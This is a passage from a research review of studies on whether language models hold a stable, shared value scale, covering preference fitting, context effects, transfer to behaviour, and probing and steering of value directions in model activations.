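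One can also change the sign of the reward in the true pair and have the planner change it back, which leaves the choices the same. A person who likes kayaks and chooses them is then described as someone who dislikes kayaks and chooses what they dislike. The program for this description is only slightly longer, so simplicity does little to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also expect the true account of a human being to be much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to describe the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's planning would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer qualitative support for this conjecture but no proof.

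Small differences in program length depend on the programming language, even though they can greatly change an account's probability. If each extra bit halves that probability, ten extra bits make the account about 1,000 times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program, but the designer would have to know the true pair already. Counting running time doesn't solve the problem either, since a planner that ignores reward can run as fast as the policy itself.

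Extra assumptions about the planner or the reward solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and which goals are likely. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

The Thurstonian model makes this kind of assumption, that the network picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. This rules out the reversed planner and the planner that ignores reward. Once the researchers have made this assumption, the choices determine the fitted numbers. A high fit score doesn't confirm the assumption, because the excluded accounts fit the choices just as well.

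Information about how the agent works can replace some of these assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the four tens.

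Alice's choice is the same in both cases, but the algorithms differ. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who could read the algorithm would know whether she wanted to win or lose, if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. A neural network's activations have no such labels, so researchers would first have to establish what each quantity represents.

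### Estimating preferences and errors together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) tries to separate what language models value from how well they pursue it. Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B played three games with a scripted partner. In one, each player gets 10 tokens per round and can contribute some to a common fund. Contributing leaves the giver with less but increases the players' total earnings. Choices in all three games can also affect a separate environmental score.

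If X is the model's earnings, Y the partner's earnings and E the environmental score, the study assumes that the value of an outcome is

U = [ m((1 − a)X + aY) − q|X − Y| + vE ] / 10

The weights m, q and v set how strongly money, inequality and the environment affect the model's utility, and a is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A negative q means that inequality raises the model's utility. The study also estimates five ways in which choices can depart from this formula: noise, discounting of later rounds, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action, and occasional random choices.

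A model might contribute little because it puts no weight on its partner's payoff, or because it doesn't account for how the partner will respond in later rounds. Abels and colleagues varied the length of the games from one to five rounds, which helps separate these explanations because planning ahead makes no difference in the last round. They also repeated 100 of the 500 scenarios in each game ten times to measure how variable the choices were. They estimated the weights and the errors together, so that the uncertainty in each estimate reflected the uncertainty in the other.

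To test the method, they told the models what to care about. The estimated weights broadly followed these instructions, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. But when they told the models to care only about the environment, which corresponds to v = 1, the average estimate of v was 0.985 in one game and 0.423 in another. The lower figure could come from an error in the estimate or from a failure to follow the instructions.

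Abels and colleagues also compared predictions for scenarios left out of the fitting. The joint model did better than one that fixed the weights at their intended values and estimated only the errors, and better than one that estimated the weights but assumed almost perfect planning. Estimating both weights and errors therefore helps to predict choices. This doesn't show that the method has divided the behaviour correctly between them, and the division depends on several assumptions.

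Choices alone cannot separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise. Weights of 0.5 for money and 0.5 for the environment with a precision of 20 give the same choices as weights of 1 and 1 with a precision of 10. The study deals with this by requiring the weights to satisfy m + |q| + v = 1, which selects the first description even though both fit the choices equally well.

The precision also can't be negative, which excludes a planner that tends to choose worse options. Without this restriction, a model that cares only about inequality could have q = 1 and a positive precision, or q = −1 and a negative precision of the same size. Its choices in a one-round game would be the same in both cases, so concluding that it dislikes inequality depends on assuming that it tends to choose what it values.

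When several explanations fit the choices, the Bayesian prior favours full planning and low noise. The study also tells the models exactly how their partner will behave, so it doesn't have to estimate what they expect. With an unfamiliar partner, a model's wrong expectation about the partner's behaviour could look like selfishness. The formula contains only four motives, so the effects of any other motive may show up in the estimates as one of these or as error.

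Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation "does not establish a unique separation" between preferences and decision-making. They also note that a process that never computes the values in their formula could produce the same pattern of choices. Their method therefore doesn't test the shared-scale claim, although it can show which combinations of goals and errors predict behaviour well.

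The same models also took 15 tests adapted from economics and psychology, such as dividing money with another person, and their answers were analysed with the same formula. Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave their own and the other person's earnings about equal weight in the tests, but gave the partner's earnings almost none in the games. This difference was one of the study's main results. Errors in planning also failed to explain it, because the models still favoured their own earnings more than the tests predicted in the final round of the games, when there was nothing left to plan for. Either the weights change with the setting, or the formula omits something that affects the choices.

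## Does the fitted ranking carry over to other contexts and other behaviour?

Abels and colleagues compared tests with games and found that numbers that described a model's choices in one did not describe its choices in the other. Held-out accuracy can't reveal this failure to transfer, because the held-out pairs use the same outcomes, wording and one-letter answers as the pairs used for fitting. A rule that a network applies only to that kind of question would raise the score just as much as a scale that it uses everywhere.

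In a transfer test, researchers use the fitted numbers to predict something else, such as an exchange rate between two goods, the same choices in the middle of a writing task, or the quality of an essay. If one fixed ranking drove everything a network does, the fitted numbers would predict all of these.

### The triangle test

To measure an exchange rate, researchers can vary the quantity of one good until the network picks each side half the time. Suppose they find that a network is indifferent between saving one elephant and funding four scholarships, and between four scholarships and twelve kayaks. If each of these has a fixed value on a shared scale, then

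V(1 elephant) = V(4 scholarships) = V(12 kayaks)

and the network should also be indifferent between the elephant and twelve kayaks. Three goods allow three direct comparisons, and any two of them predict the third.

Both comparisons have to use the same number of scholarships. If the researchers found that one scholarship is worth three kayaks and multiplied by four, they would also be assuming that four scholarships are worth four times as much as one. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) describes the multiplying version of the rule, called cardinal consistency. If price matters twice as much to a buyer as speed, and speed three times as much as looks, then price should matter six times as much as looks. A buyer who says price matters only three times as much as looks still has the order right but violates cardinal consistency.

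Suppose the network is indifferent between the elephant and 30 kayaks. It would then choose the elephant over 20 kayaks and 20 kayaks over the four scholarships, although it is indifferent between the scholarships and the elephant. No fixed values can produce all three results. The network might be using different criteria for different pairs, such as cost when it compares scholarships with kayaks and harm to a living thing when one option involves an elephant. Or it might have a shared scale on which kayaks are worth less when the prompt mentions an elephant. Measurement error could also explain the mismatch, because errors in the two measured rates multiply. If each measured rate were 25% too low, the true third rate would be about 78% higher than predicted.

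Passing the test would make the exchange rates more trustworthy as a summary of the network's choices, and would be evidence against rules that switch criteria from pair to pair. It would not show that the network assigns a value to each option separately, because a network that compares options attribute by attribute with fixed weights would also pass, as would a lookup table with consistent answers.

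In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the dollar values that language models assign to differences between offers add up. They gave six models a description of a user's tastes and two offers, such as two flights at stated prices, and asked how much the price of the second offer would need to change to make the user indifferent between them. If the second offer is $40 better than the first, and a third is $30 better than the second, the third should be $70 better than the first.

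For each model, 96 comparisons checked a direct answer against a sum of steps. The difference between the two was statistically significant in 6.2% of comparisons for Qwen 3.6 27B and 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, against about 5% expected by chance for a perfectly consistent model. But the direct answer and the sum clearly favoured different offers in at most four comparisons for any model. The models' dollar amounts were therefore much less consistent than their rankings, and exchange rates depend on those amounts.

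This evidence is indirect, because the models were estimating someone else's preferences and giving dollar figures instead of making forced choices. Many of the inconsistencies were also small. The best single set of values typically differed from a model's answers by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but by 19% to 45% for hotels.

### The same choices in five writing contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether the task surrounding a choice affects the answer. They asked language models to choose between two options while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video-blog script, and with no stated task. The models could reason briefly before answering. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made over 1.2 million choices. About half were between countries, and the rest were between pairs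 drawn from 50 outcomes in six categories: human lives, money, animals, world events, AI systems gaining power, and the model's own fate. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate Thurstonian model to these outcomes for each language model in each context.

The broad order across categories hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But the list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and the overall order of outcomes that different is unlikely to change much. Pairs that are far apart inflate a fit score in the same way.

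Rankings within categories changed more. Averaged across models, 60.8% of the 50 outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For outcomes about human lives, the correlation between Qwen3-30B's two most different contexts was only 0.42. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

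Trhlik and colleagues also measured how much the exchange rates between outcomes changed across the five contexts. For each pair of outcomes, they divided one fitted utility by the other, with "no change" fixed at zero, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. Suppose one outcome has a utility of 1.0 and another 0.5, a ratio of 2. If the second falls to 0.2 in another context, the ratio becomes 5. The exchange rate has shifted 2.5-fold, although the order of the two outcomes is the same.

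The median shift, averaged over the five models, was 2.47-fold, ranging from 1.69-fold for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68-fold for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This measure takes the most extreme of five estimates, so random error alone would push it above 1. It can also become very large when the utility in the denominator is near zero. Using $1 million or $100 million as the denominator reduces this problem and gave a median shift of 1.89-fold for human lives.

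Trhlik and colleagues interpret the 1.89-fold shift in the ratio of utilities as a near-doubling of the money that a model would exchange for a life. That follows only if utility rises in proportion to money. On the logarithmic curves that Mazeika and colleagues used, a small change in utility can mean a large change in quantity, so the exchange rate could have shifted by much more or much less than 1.89-fold.

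Trhlik and colleagues also reworded the questions and varied the sampling temperature, to check whether these changes would have effects similar to changing the context. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on country comparisons, such as which of two countries has better "vibes". Changing the writing context significantly altered the country rankings in 22 of 60 tests (37%). Rewording did so in 3 of 30 (10%), and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about the rate expected by chance. For this model and these questions, context matters more than wording or randomness. But we can't tell from these controls how much of the 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates would have appeared without a change of context.

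A context effect can also occur without a change in values. One of the country questions was which country has the higher life expectancy, which has a correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ranking on this question still changed significantly between contexts in six of ten tests. Context may also change what the model thinks the user expects. For example, it might pick a more provocative option because it is writing a Reddit post. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences themselves shift or only the model's guess about those expectations.

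### Working for a preferred outcome

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They used the 28 rankings mentioned earlier, which cover seven models and four domains and have a mean held-out accuracy of 94.4%. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

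One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. A panel of three other models then compared the two resulting texts without seeing either outcome. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the panel could detect a difference in quality.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Comparisons won by the first, excluding ties | 95% interval |
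|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Outcome the model ranks high | Healthcare at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

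The preferred outcome made little or no difference to the quality of the work. The panel also declared ties in 54% of the 8,400 comparisons in the first row, which makes any overall advantage even smaller. Pairs with a larger gap in fitted utility showed no reliable improvement, and neither did essays for which the models could reason first. The models did better work when told to try hard, so they were capable of it.

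The models wrote worse texts when winning would fund something harmful, which shows that they took the sponsor into account. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose, so this could be a specific learned reaction to harmful requests rather than the low end of a general value scale.

Most of the low-ranked outcomes were not harmful. In three of the four domains, every outcome saved someone or something, so a typical comparison was between saving many and saving few, which makes the null result less surprising. The fourth domain consisted of policies, including some that the models strongly disfavoured, such as a total ban on abortion. But a larger utility gap didn't reliably improve the work there either.

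A model could have a shared scale and still produce these results. Such a scale would determine which option the model picks, but each prompt in this experiment mentioned only one outcome, so the model had nothing to choose between. Similarly, a professional translator may prefer one charity to another and do equally good work for both. The results do count against treating fitted utilities as motives. For example, they give no support to the expectation that a model will do poor work whenever the result would benefit a low-ranked country.

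### Advice, refusals and random picks

Some behaviour follows the ranking. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) took every pair of 72 potential donation recipients and asked five unnamed frontier models which of the two they preferred. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models which of the two a user should donate to. The rank correlation between the preferences and the advice was between 0.94 and 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the correlation with their preferences was between 0.80 and 0.91.

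The advice question is fairly close to the original one, since both involve choosing between two recipients. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. The refusals are more informative. Models often declined to give this advice, and Slama and colleagues counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked lower, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. A single value for each recipient could explain both the ranking and the refusals, but so could controversy, if models rank controversial recipients lower and are also more reluctant to discuss them.

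The link mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured performance. They told the models that correct answers to reading-comprehension questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed signs of the opposite, and two showed no relationship. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. They found no significant effects on harder tasks that required tools, such as web research and computer security puzzles, but they tested only ten recipients on these tasks and warn that they could have missed small effects.

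Slama and colleagues offer two explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. Training models to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences when a user needs a task done well. If so, preferences might have more effect in ambiguous situations or after weaker helpfulness training. Alternatively, the preferences may be learned associations that are strong enough to produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on anything else. Only the first explanation requires the model to have a preference that is being suppressed.

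Preferences can also affect behaviour when a user asks a model to ignore them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100, then asked them in new conversations to pick one of two activities completely at random. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. When the model could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14. The ratings may partly reflect what GPT-5.5 thinks is good for the user, because separate ratings of user welfare predicted its picks almost as well (0.80).

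In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues also asked models to send money using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Every model made more attempts for some recipients than for others. This shows that the outcome of a task can affect a model's persistence, even though it had no detectable effect on writing quality in Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison.

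But how hard the models tried did not simply depend on whom they chose. When GPT-5.5 could choose the recipient, it made fewer attempts than in eight of the other 14 conditions. If one value determined both whom it picked and how hard it tried, we would expect this condition to rank near the top. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did try hardest when they could choose, but they tried less hard when Betley and colleagues assigned them the same recipients, so having a choice seems in itself to have increased their persistence.

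### A scale that depends on context

These results refute the idea that each model has one fixed ranking that drives all its behaviour. Rankings of similar outcomes change with the writing task, and a high-ranked outcome can determine a model's advice without improving its work. A shared scale remains possible, because it could take context as an input and affect only choices.

On a fixed scale, an option x has the same value V(x) in every context. If the scale depends on the context c, the option's value is V(x, c), and the network picks whichever option has the higher value in that context. This could happen, for example, if the internal directions that represent value depend on the persona the network adopts.

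Suppose one elephant matches four scholarships and twelve kayaks with no writing task, but two scholarships and ten kayaks in a Reddit post. If the network has a context-dependent scale, the triangle test should succeed within each context. Four scholarships should match twelve kayaks with no writing task, and two should match ten in the Reddit post. Combining a rate from one context with a rate from the other would give wrong predictions. If the network instead uses different criteria for different pairs, the test could fail even when all three comparisons come from the same context.

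A change in exchange rates between contexts is therefore weak evidence against a shared scale, while repeated failures within one context would be stronger evidence. Trhlik and colleagues have released their data, which include every pair of the 50 outcomes in every context, so other researchers could check whether one set of values fits the choices within each context better than a set of local rules does.

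Appealing to context can also make the shared-scale claim impossible to test with choices. If the context includes the other option in the pair, V(x, c) can fit any choices by assigning 1 to whichever option the network picks and 0 to the other. A network might compute values that depend on the other option, but researchers would have to look inside it to find out. Choices can test the claim only if the context stays the same across many pairs, as the writing task does.

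The argument that a scale need not affect effort can explain Zhou and Ackerman's results, but not the gap that Abels and colleagues found, because the models in that study made choices in both the tests and the games. A defender of the shared scale would have to say that the values changed between the two settings. That may be true, but then values fitted in one setting can't be assumed to predict choices in the other. An exchange rate measured with forced-choice questions would need a separate check before anyone used it to predict what the same model would choose while writing a news article or playing a game.

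## What have probes and steering found inside language models?

Choices alone can't show whether a network computes a value for each option, so several groups have looked for one in the activations. Mazeika and colleagues did this for the same 500 outcomes that they used in the forced choices. They recorded a network's activations for one outcome at a time and trained linear probes to predict a mean and a variance for each. For the mean, a linear probe computes

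μ̂ = w·x + b

where x is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The weights also define a direction in activation space. The further a text's activations lie in that direction, the higher the utility that the probe predicts.

They then tested how well the predicted utilities account for the network's choices between pairs. The probe's accuracy in each network's best layer rises with network size, and in the largest networks it approaches that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. This supports the readout claim. It also adds evidence that forced choices can't provide, because the probe reads each outcome without a second option to compare it with.

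A convincing test of a probe's accuracy needs outcomes that were absent from its training. A layer of a large network has thousands of activations, enough for a linear probe to match almost any 500 numbers to the 500 texts it was trained on.

### Information that a network holds and information that it uses

Even a probe that works on new outcomes may read a value that the network never computes. Take the earlier system that chose between numbers of lives and sums of money by always putting lives first. Suppose its activations record three facts about each outcome:

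- a is 1 if the outcome saves lives and 0 if it pays money.
- b is 0, 1 or 2 for saving 1, 10 or 100 lives, and 0 for any sum of money.
- c is 0, 1 or 2 for $10, $1,000 or $100,000, and 0 for any number of lives.

The sum 3a + b + c equals 5, 4 and 3 for the lives and 2, 1 and 0 for the money, which are exactly the utilities that fit the system's choices. A linear probe could find these weights and read the utilities without error, even though the system never computes the sum. Language models have to represent facts like those encoded by a, b and c to predict text, regardless of their preferences. Similarly, in Piantadosi and Hayden's simulation, a signal correlated at 0.83 with a difference in value that the chooser never calculated.

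Researchers therefore change the activations and see how the choices change. Let h be the activations in one layer and v the direction of interest, scaled to length 1.

- *Steering* replaces h with h + c·v, where c sets the dose.
- *Removal* replaces h with h − (h·v)v. The term h·v measures how far the activations lie along v, so every text ends up with a reading of zero.

Steering tests whether choices respond to a change along the direction, and removal tests whether normal choices depend on it. Successful steering does not establish a shared scale, because it could change a choice by triggering a different local rule. In the example, steering the representation of a sum of money along the probe's direction would raise a, and the system might then apply the rule for outcomes that save lives.

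### Reading preferences between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, applied all three methods to choices between tasks. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let the model choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from five collections, including real chatbot conversations, competition mathematics and harmful requests. After fitting a utility to each task, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations around the marker that ends the user's message. They used 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and the remaining 1,000 for testing.

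On the test tasks, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. Gilg and colleagues also sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained probes on 13 of them, and tested each probe on the topic left out. The correlations fell only to 0.834 and 0.872. If each topic had its own scale in an unrelated direction, a probe trained on coding and mathematics would not work on fiction, so this is evidence against the simplest kind of domain-specific scale. But these correlations pool the predictions for all topics, so part of the success may come from ranking whole topics correctly, such as putting harmful requests below everything else.

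A probe might also predict preferences from what a task is about. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns text into a list of numbers describing its content. The probes on the two language models' activations predicted utilities better than this baseline, and the gap widened for unseen topics. They acknowledge that the baseline may have picked up some evaluative information as well as descriptive content, because they trained it on the same utilities.

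A clearer test is to change the preference while keeping the task fixed, because a probe that responded only to the task's content would not change its reading. When the prompt included a sentence like "You adore cheese", the probe's readings for tasks about cheese shifted with the network's choices (a correlation of about 0.95). The readings also followed the choices when two considerations conflicted, as in a mathematics problem about cheese given to a network that had been told to love one and hate the other. Another experiment changed only one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, from fascination with a subject to boredom with it. Among 50 tasks, the probe's reading shifted most for the one about that subject in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

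Other directions also predict preferences. Gilg and colleagues deleted the first direction from Gemma's recorded activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Each new probe predicted held-out tasks almost as well as the first, but predictions for unseen topics became much worse after the first deletion. They conclude that the later probes relied on topic-specific cues. So one direction generalises across topics, but an ordinary held-out test would barely distinguish it from many others.

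Attempts to connect measured values with other behaviour have been less successful. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one group that compared a model's measured value weights with the model's own ratings of corresponding actions. The correlations were roughly 0.1 to 0.3, and some were negative. The paper also notes that earlier work on probing and steering cultural values did not establish whether different models use the same direction. On *GYROval* itself, a model's score can shift by more than 20% of the scale when the framing changes, although the ranking of the models is fairly stable.

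### Steering the choice

Gilg and colleagues then steered Gemma's choices in 150 pairs of tasks, presenting each pair in both orders. As the network processed the prompt, they added the direction to its activations for the words of one task and subtracted it for the words of the other. At the largest dose they report, 6% of the average length of the activation vector, Gemma chose the task they had steered upwards about 99% of the time. A random direction at the same dose had no effect.

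The effect was about as large when one task was harmful and the other harmless. If the direction had worked only within one kind of task, that would have suggested separate scales. Gilg and colleagues chose the range of doses after seeing the results and call it exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on that choice.

Steering can also change Gemma's choice when applied to its activations for the first task. Because Gemma processes text from left to right, this can work only by changing how it represents that task. Some information that influences the choice is therefore attached to each option separately, as the shared-scale claim requires, but that information may be a few attributes rather than an overall value.

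Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the effect, and the effect was lopsided. When both tasks were harmless, steering one downwards at a high enough dose made the network avoid it every time, while steering it upwards made little difference. If a choice depended only on the difference between two values, raising one should have the same effect as lowering the other by the same amount. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the network already values most ordinary tasks highly, so there is little room to raise their value. A shared scale could have such a ceiling, but then a given dose would not always change value by the same amount.

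The researchers also tried to find where Gemma holds its decision. They ran a pair of tasks in one order, recorded the activations at the marker that ends the user's message, and copied them into a run with the order reversed, a technique called activation patching. Copying any single layer from 28 to 34 changed more than half of the choices, while copying layer 35 or any single layer up to 24 changed almost none. Steering had worked best in earlier layers, 17 to 26, when applied to the words of the tasks. This suggests that the network first represents each task and then stores a decision at the end of the message.

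When Gilg and colleagues patched all layers in a smaller set of prompts, 84% of choices changed if the two runs contained the same tasks. When they replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones, 31% still changed. Part of the stored decision therefore specifies a position to pick, whatever task is there, and the rest depends on the preferred task being available. They call this evidence tentative. The results would fit a network that values both tasks and then compares the values, but a network that compares attributes would also have to store its decision somewhere.

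Steering failed in Qwen, even though the probe predicts its preferences more accurately than Gemma's. In the layer where the probe worked best, its predictions had a correlation of 0.946 with the fitted utilities, but steering moved the choice by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Doses up to 40 times larger didn't produce a reliable effect. The experiment was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks. Qwen also sends each token through only some of its parameters, and Gilg and colleagues note that steering tends to be weaker in networks of this type. So Qwen may well use a value direction, but the probe's accuracy doesn't establish that it does.

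### Removing the direction

If Gemma normally chose by comparing positions along this one direction, deleting the direction should disrupt its choices. Gilg and colleagues deleted it from the activations for every token and had Gemma choose again. Its most common answer stayed the same in 98% to 99% of pairs, even in layer 23, where steering works best. Deleting a random direction had a larger effect, leaving between 75% and about 96% of answers unchanged.

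They think the simplest explanation is that the network's choice draws on many other directions, so it doesn't need this one. They also consider that one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter. The second explanation is harder to accept, because each random direction was also one out of 5,376, and removing it changed more choices.

The removal result doesn't refute the shared-scale claim, because that claim allows a value to be spread over many directions or stored in several copies. But it does mean that successful steering has not identified the quantity Gemma compares without intervention. The direction may be one copy of that quantity, or it may be a convenient way to change several attributes at once. Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction exists that predicts and steers choices, not that it is unique. Their options were also all tasks for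 the network to carry out, so the experiments don't test whether the same direction predicts and steers choices between states of the world, such as gaining a kayak or introducing a carbon tax.

Bianco and Shiller (2026) found an even wider gap between what probes can read and what the model uses in a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B-it. They asked it to pick 1, 2 or 3 and promised it that many points. Some prompts added that picking 3 would cause pain, and others that picking 2 would bring pleasure, at various intensities. A linear probe separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first layers. But every prompt contained the word "pain" or "pleasure", and the probes were trained and scored on the same prompts. Bianco and Shiller accept that the probes show only that the distinction is accessible, and that the wording may explain much of the separation.

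They then steered the network along the direction from pain to pleasure in layer 15, at the last token of the prompt. Small doses had almost no effect. Before steering, the logit for answering 2 was 1.25 higher than the logit for 3. The largest dose towards pleasure raised this gap by 0.94, and the same dose towards pain lowered it by 1.56. An equal dose along the direction that sets the two output logits moved the gap by 50 or more. In layer 13, steering towards pleasure made the network less likely to pick 2.

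Removing the pain–pleasure direction lowered the gap only from 1.25 to 1.125. Replacing all the activations at that point with the average for pain prompts, or for pleasure prompts, didn't change the gap. Later layers can still read the word "pain" from earlier in the prompt, which may be why these interventions did so little. Bianco and Shiller studied only one network and the first 16 of its 42 layers, so the choice may also depend on computations they did not examine.

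### One direction and several personas

A network's choices change when a prompt gives it a persona, such as a mathematician who dislikes creative writing or a villain who enjoys cruelty. Gilg and colleagues used six personas to test whether each has its own value direction. They took the probe trained on Gemma's default assistant, applied it to each persona's activations, and compared its predictions with utilities fitted to that persona's choices.

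The villain is the most informative case. Its utilities have a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that only predicted the assistant's utilities should have about the same correlation with the villain's. The probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the villain's utilities. Predictions also beat the corresponding baseline in all 42 pairings of a training persona with a different test persona, counting the assistant as a persona.

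Steering carried over more completely across personas. Using the direction from the assistant, Gilg and colleagues moved the rate at which the model chose the steered task from about 5% to 95%, on average, across the six personas. They could even make the villain choose helpful tasks, which suggests that the direction doesn't merely strengthen obedience to the persona prompt.

So the personas partly share a direction, but the ranking along it changes. Among the six prompted personas, a probe's predictions for a new persona resembled the training persona's ranking more than the new one's. Their average correlation with the new persona's utilities was only 0.43, while their correlation with the training persona's utilities was 0.67.

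The evidence is mixed for personas that researchers create by training the network instead of prompting it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the standard version of the model beat the baseline for all eleven trained personas. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the correlations were close to zero (−0.10 and 0.05) whichever version of the model they trained the probe on. The sadist training may have given the network a partly new way of representing its preferences.

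One would expect a shared direction with changing rankings from the context-dependent scale V(x, c), where the context c includes the persona.

### Value and agreement

A direction that changes choices may represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues found that their probe gave higher readings for true statements than for false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

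Lu, Song and Wang had already reported a similar overlap in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025). They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option," and looked for the direction along which its activations varied most just before it answered. In layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variation, and the activations' position along it had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decision.

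Steering along the direction also changed how the network classified news headlines as positive or negative, although that task used different answer letters. Steering affected choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". Lu and colleagues tested eight language models in total, and steering worked for both value judgements and headlines in every one. This is evidence that one direction can influence different kinds of judgement, which is more than we would expect if each domain had a separate scale.

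But the influence extends to facts. When the network judged statements about the alphabet, such as whether "a" comes before "b", the positions of its activations along the judgement direction had a correlation of 0.995 with their positions along a direction derived from the alphabet task. That figure probably overstates the overlap, because true and false statements are likely to form two separate clusters, and positions along any two directions that separate those clusters well will be highly correlated. Even so, Lu and colleagues conclude that a single axis, which they call the Valence-Assent Axis, represents both what is good and what is true.

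Agreement with a statement could explain much of this, since a network about to answer "support" and one about to answer "right" are both endorsing something. A signal of endorsement is different from a value that the network computes for each option and then compares, and that signal might appear only after the comparison. Choosing between a kayak and a carbon tax also doesn't involve endorsing a statement.

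Lu and colleagues expect the axis to have little influence on tasks that don't require a stance, such as calculating 3 + 8. They describe it as the main linear part of a structure that may be more complicated, in which a second direction seems to represent how strong a judgement is. They have not yet tested aesthetic judgements or models without instruction training.

### The same outcome after different histories

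Andy Han, David Chalmers and Pavel Izmailov proposed in 2026 that language models have a "functional welfare axis", a direction that represents how well things are going. They trained networks to collect points in a text maze using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. They then derived one direction from episodes that ended on a rewarding tile and another from episodes that ended on a punishing tile.

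After training, the directions for good and bad outcomes were almost exact opposites in one layer (cosine −0.947, where −1 means exactly opposite), so the two lay nearly on a single line. Changing activations along these directions also affected behaviour outside the maze.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested whether a direction of this kind measures how good an outcome is. They studied outcomes that had already happened in a game, not utilities fitted to choices, but they tested the interpretation of a value direction in more detail than most studies of choice do.

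Li and colleagues studied a network that makes 15 moves in an 11-by-11 maze. At some point, an unavoidable wind carries it onto a tile that adds or subtracts 15 points. The game has two versions, and only one includes a sentence announcing the tile three steps in advance. The researchers subtracted the average activations after bad outcomes from the average after good ones to get an outcome direction. They then tested how well this direction separated good outcomes from bad ones in new mazes.

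If the direction measures the value of the outcome, the wording of the report and the history of the game shouldn't matter once the network knows the result. To test wording, the researchers reported the score change either as a number or as a sentence. To test history, they derived the direction from games with an announcement and applied it to games without one, explicitly reporting the score in the same way in both. The networks always answered correctly when asked whether the wind had raised or lowered the score.

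They measured separation by the probability that a randomly chosen good outcome has a higher reading than a randomly chosen bad one, which is 0.5 by chance. The share of the signal kept is

(separation in the new condition − 0.5) / (separation in the original condition − 0.5)

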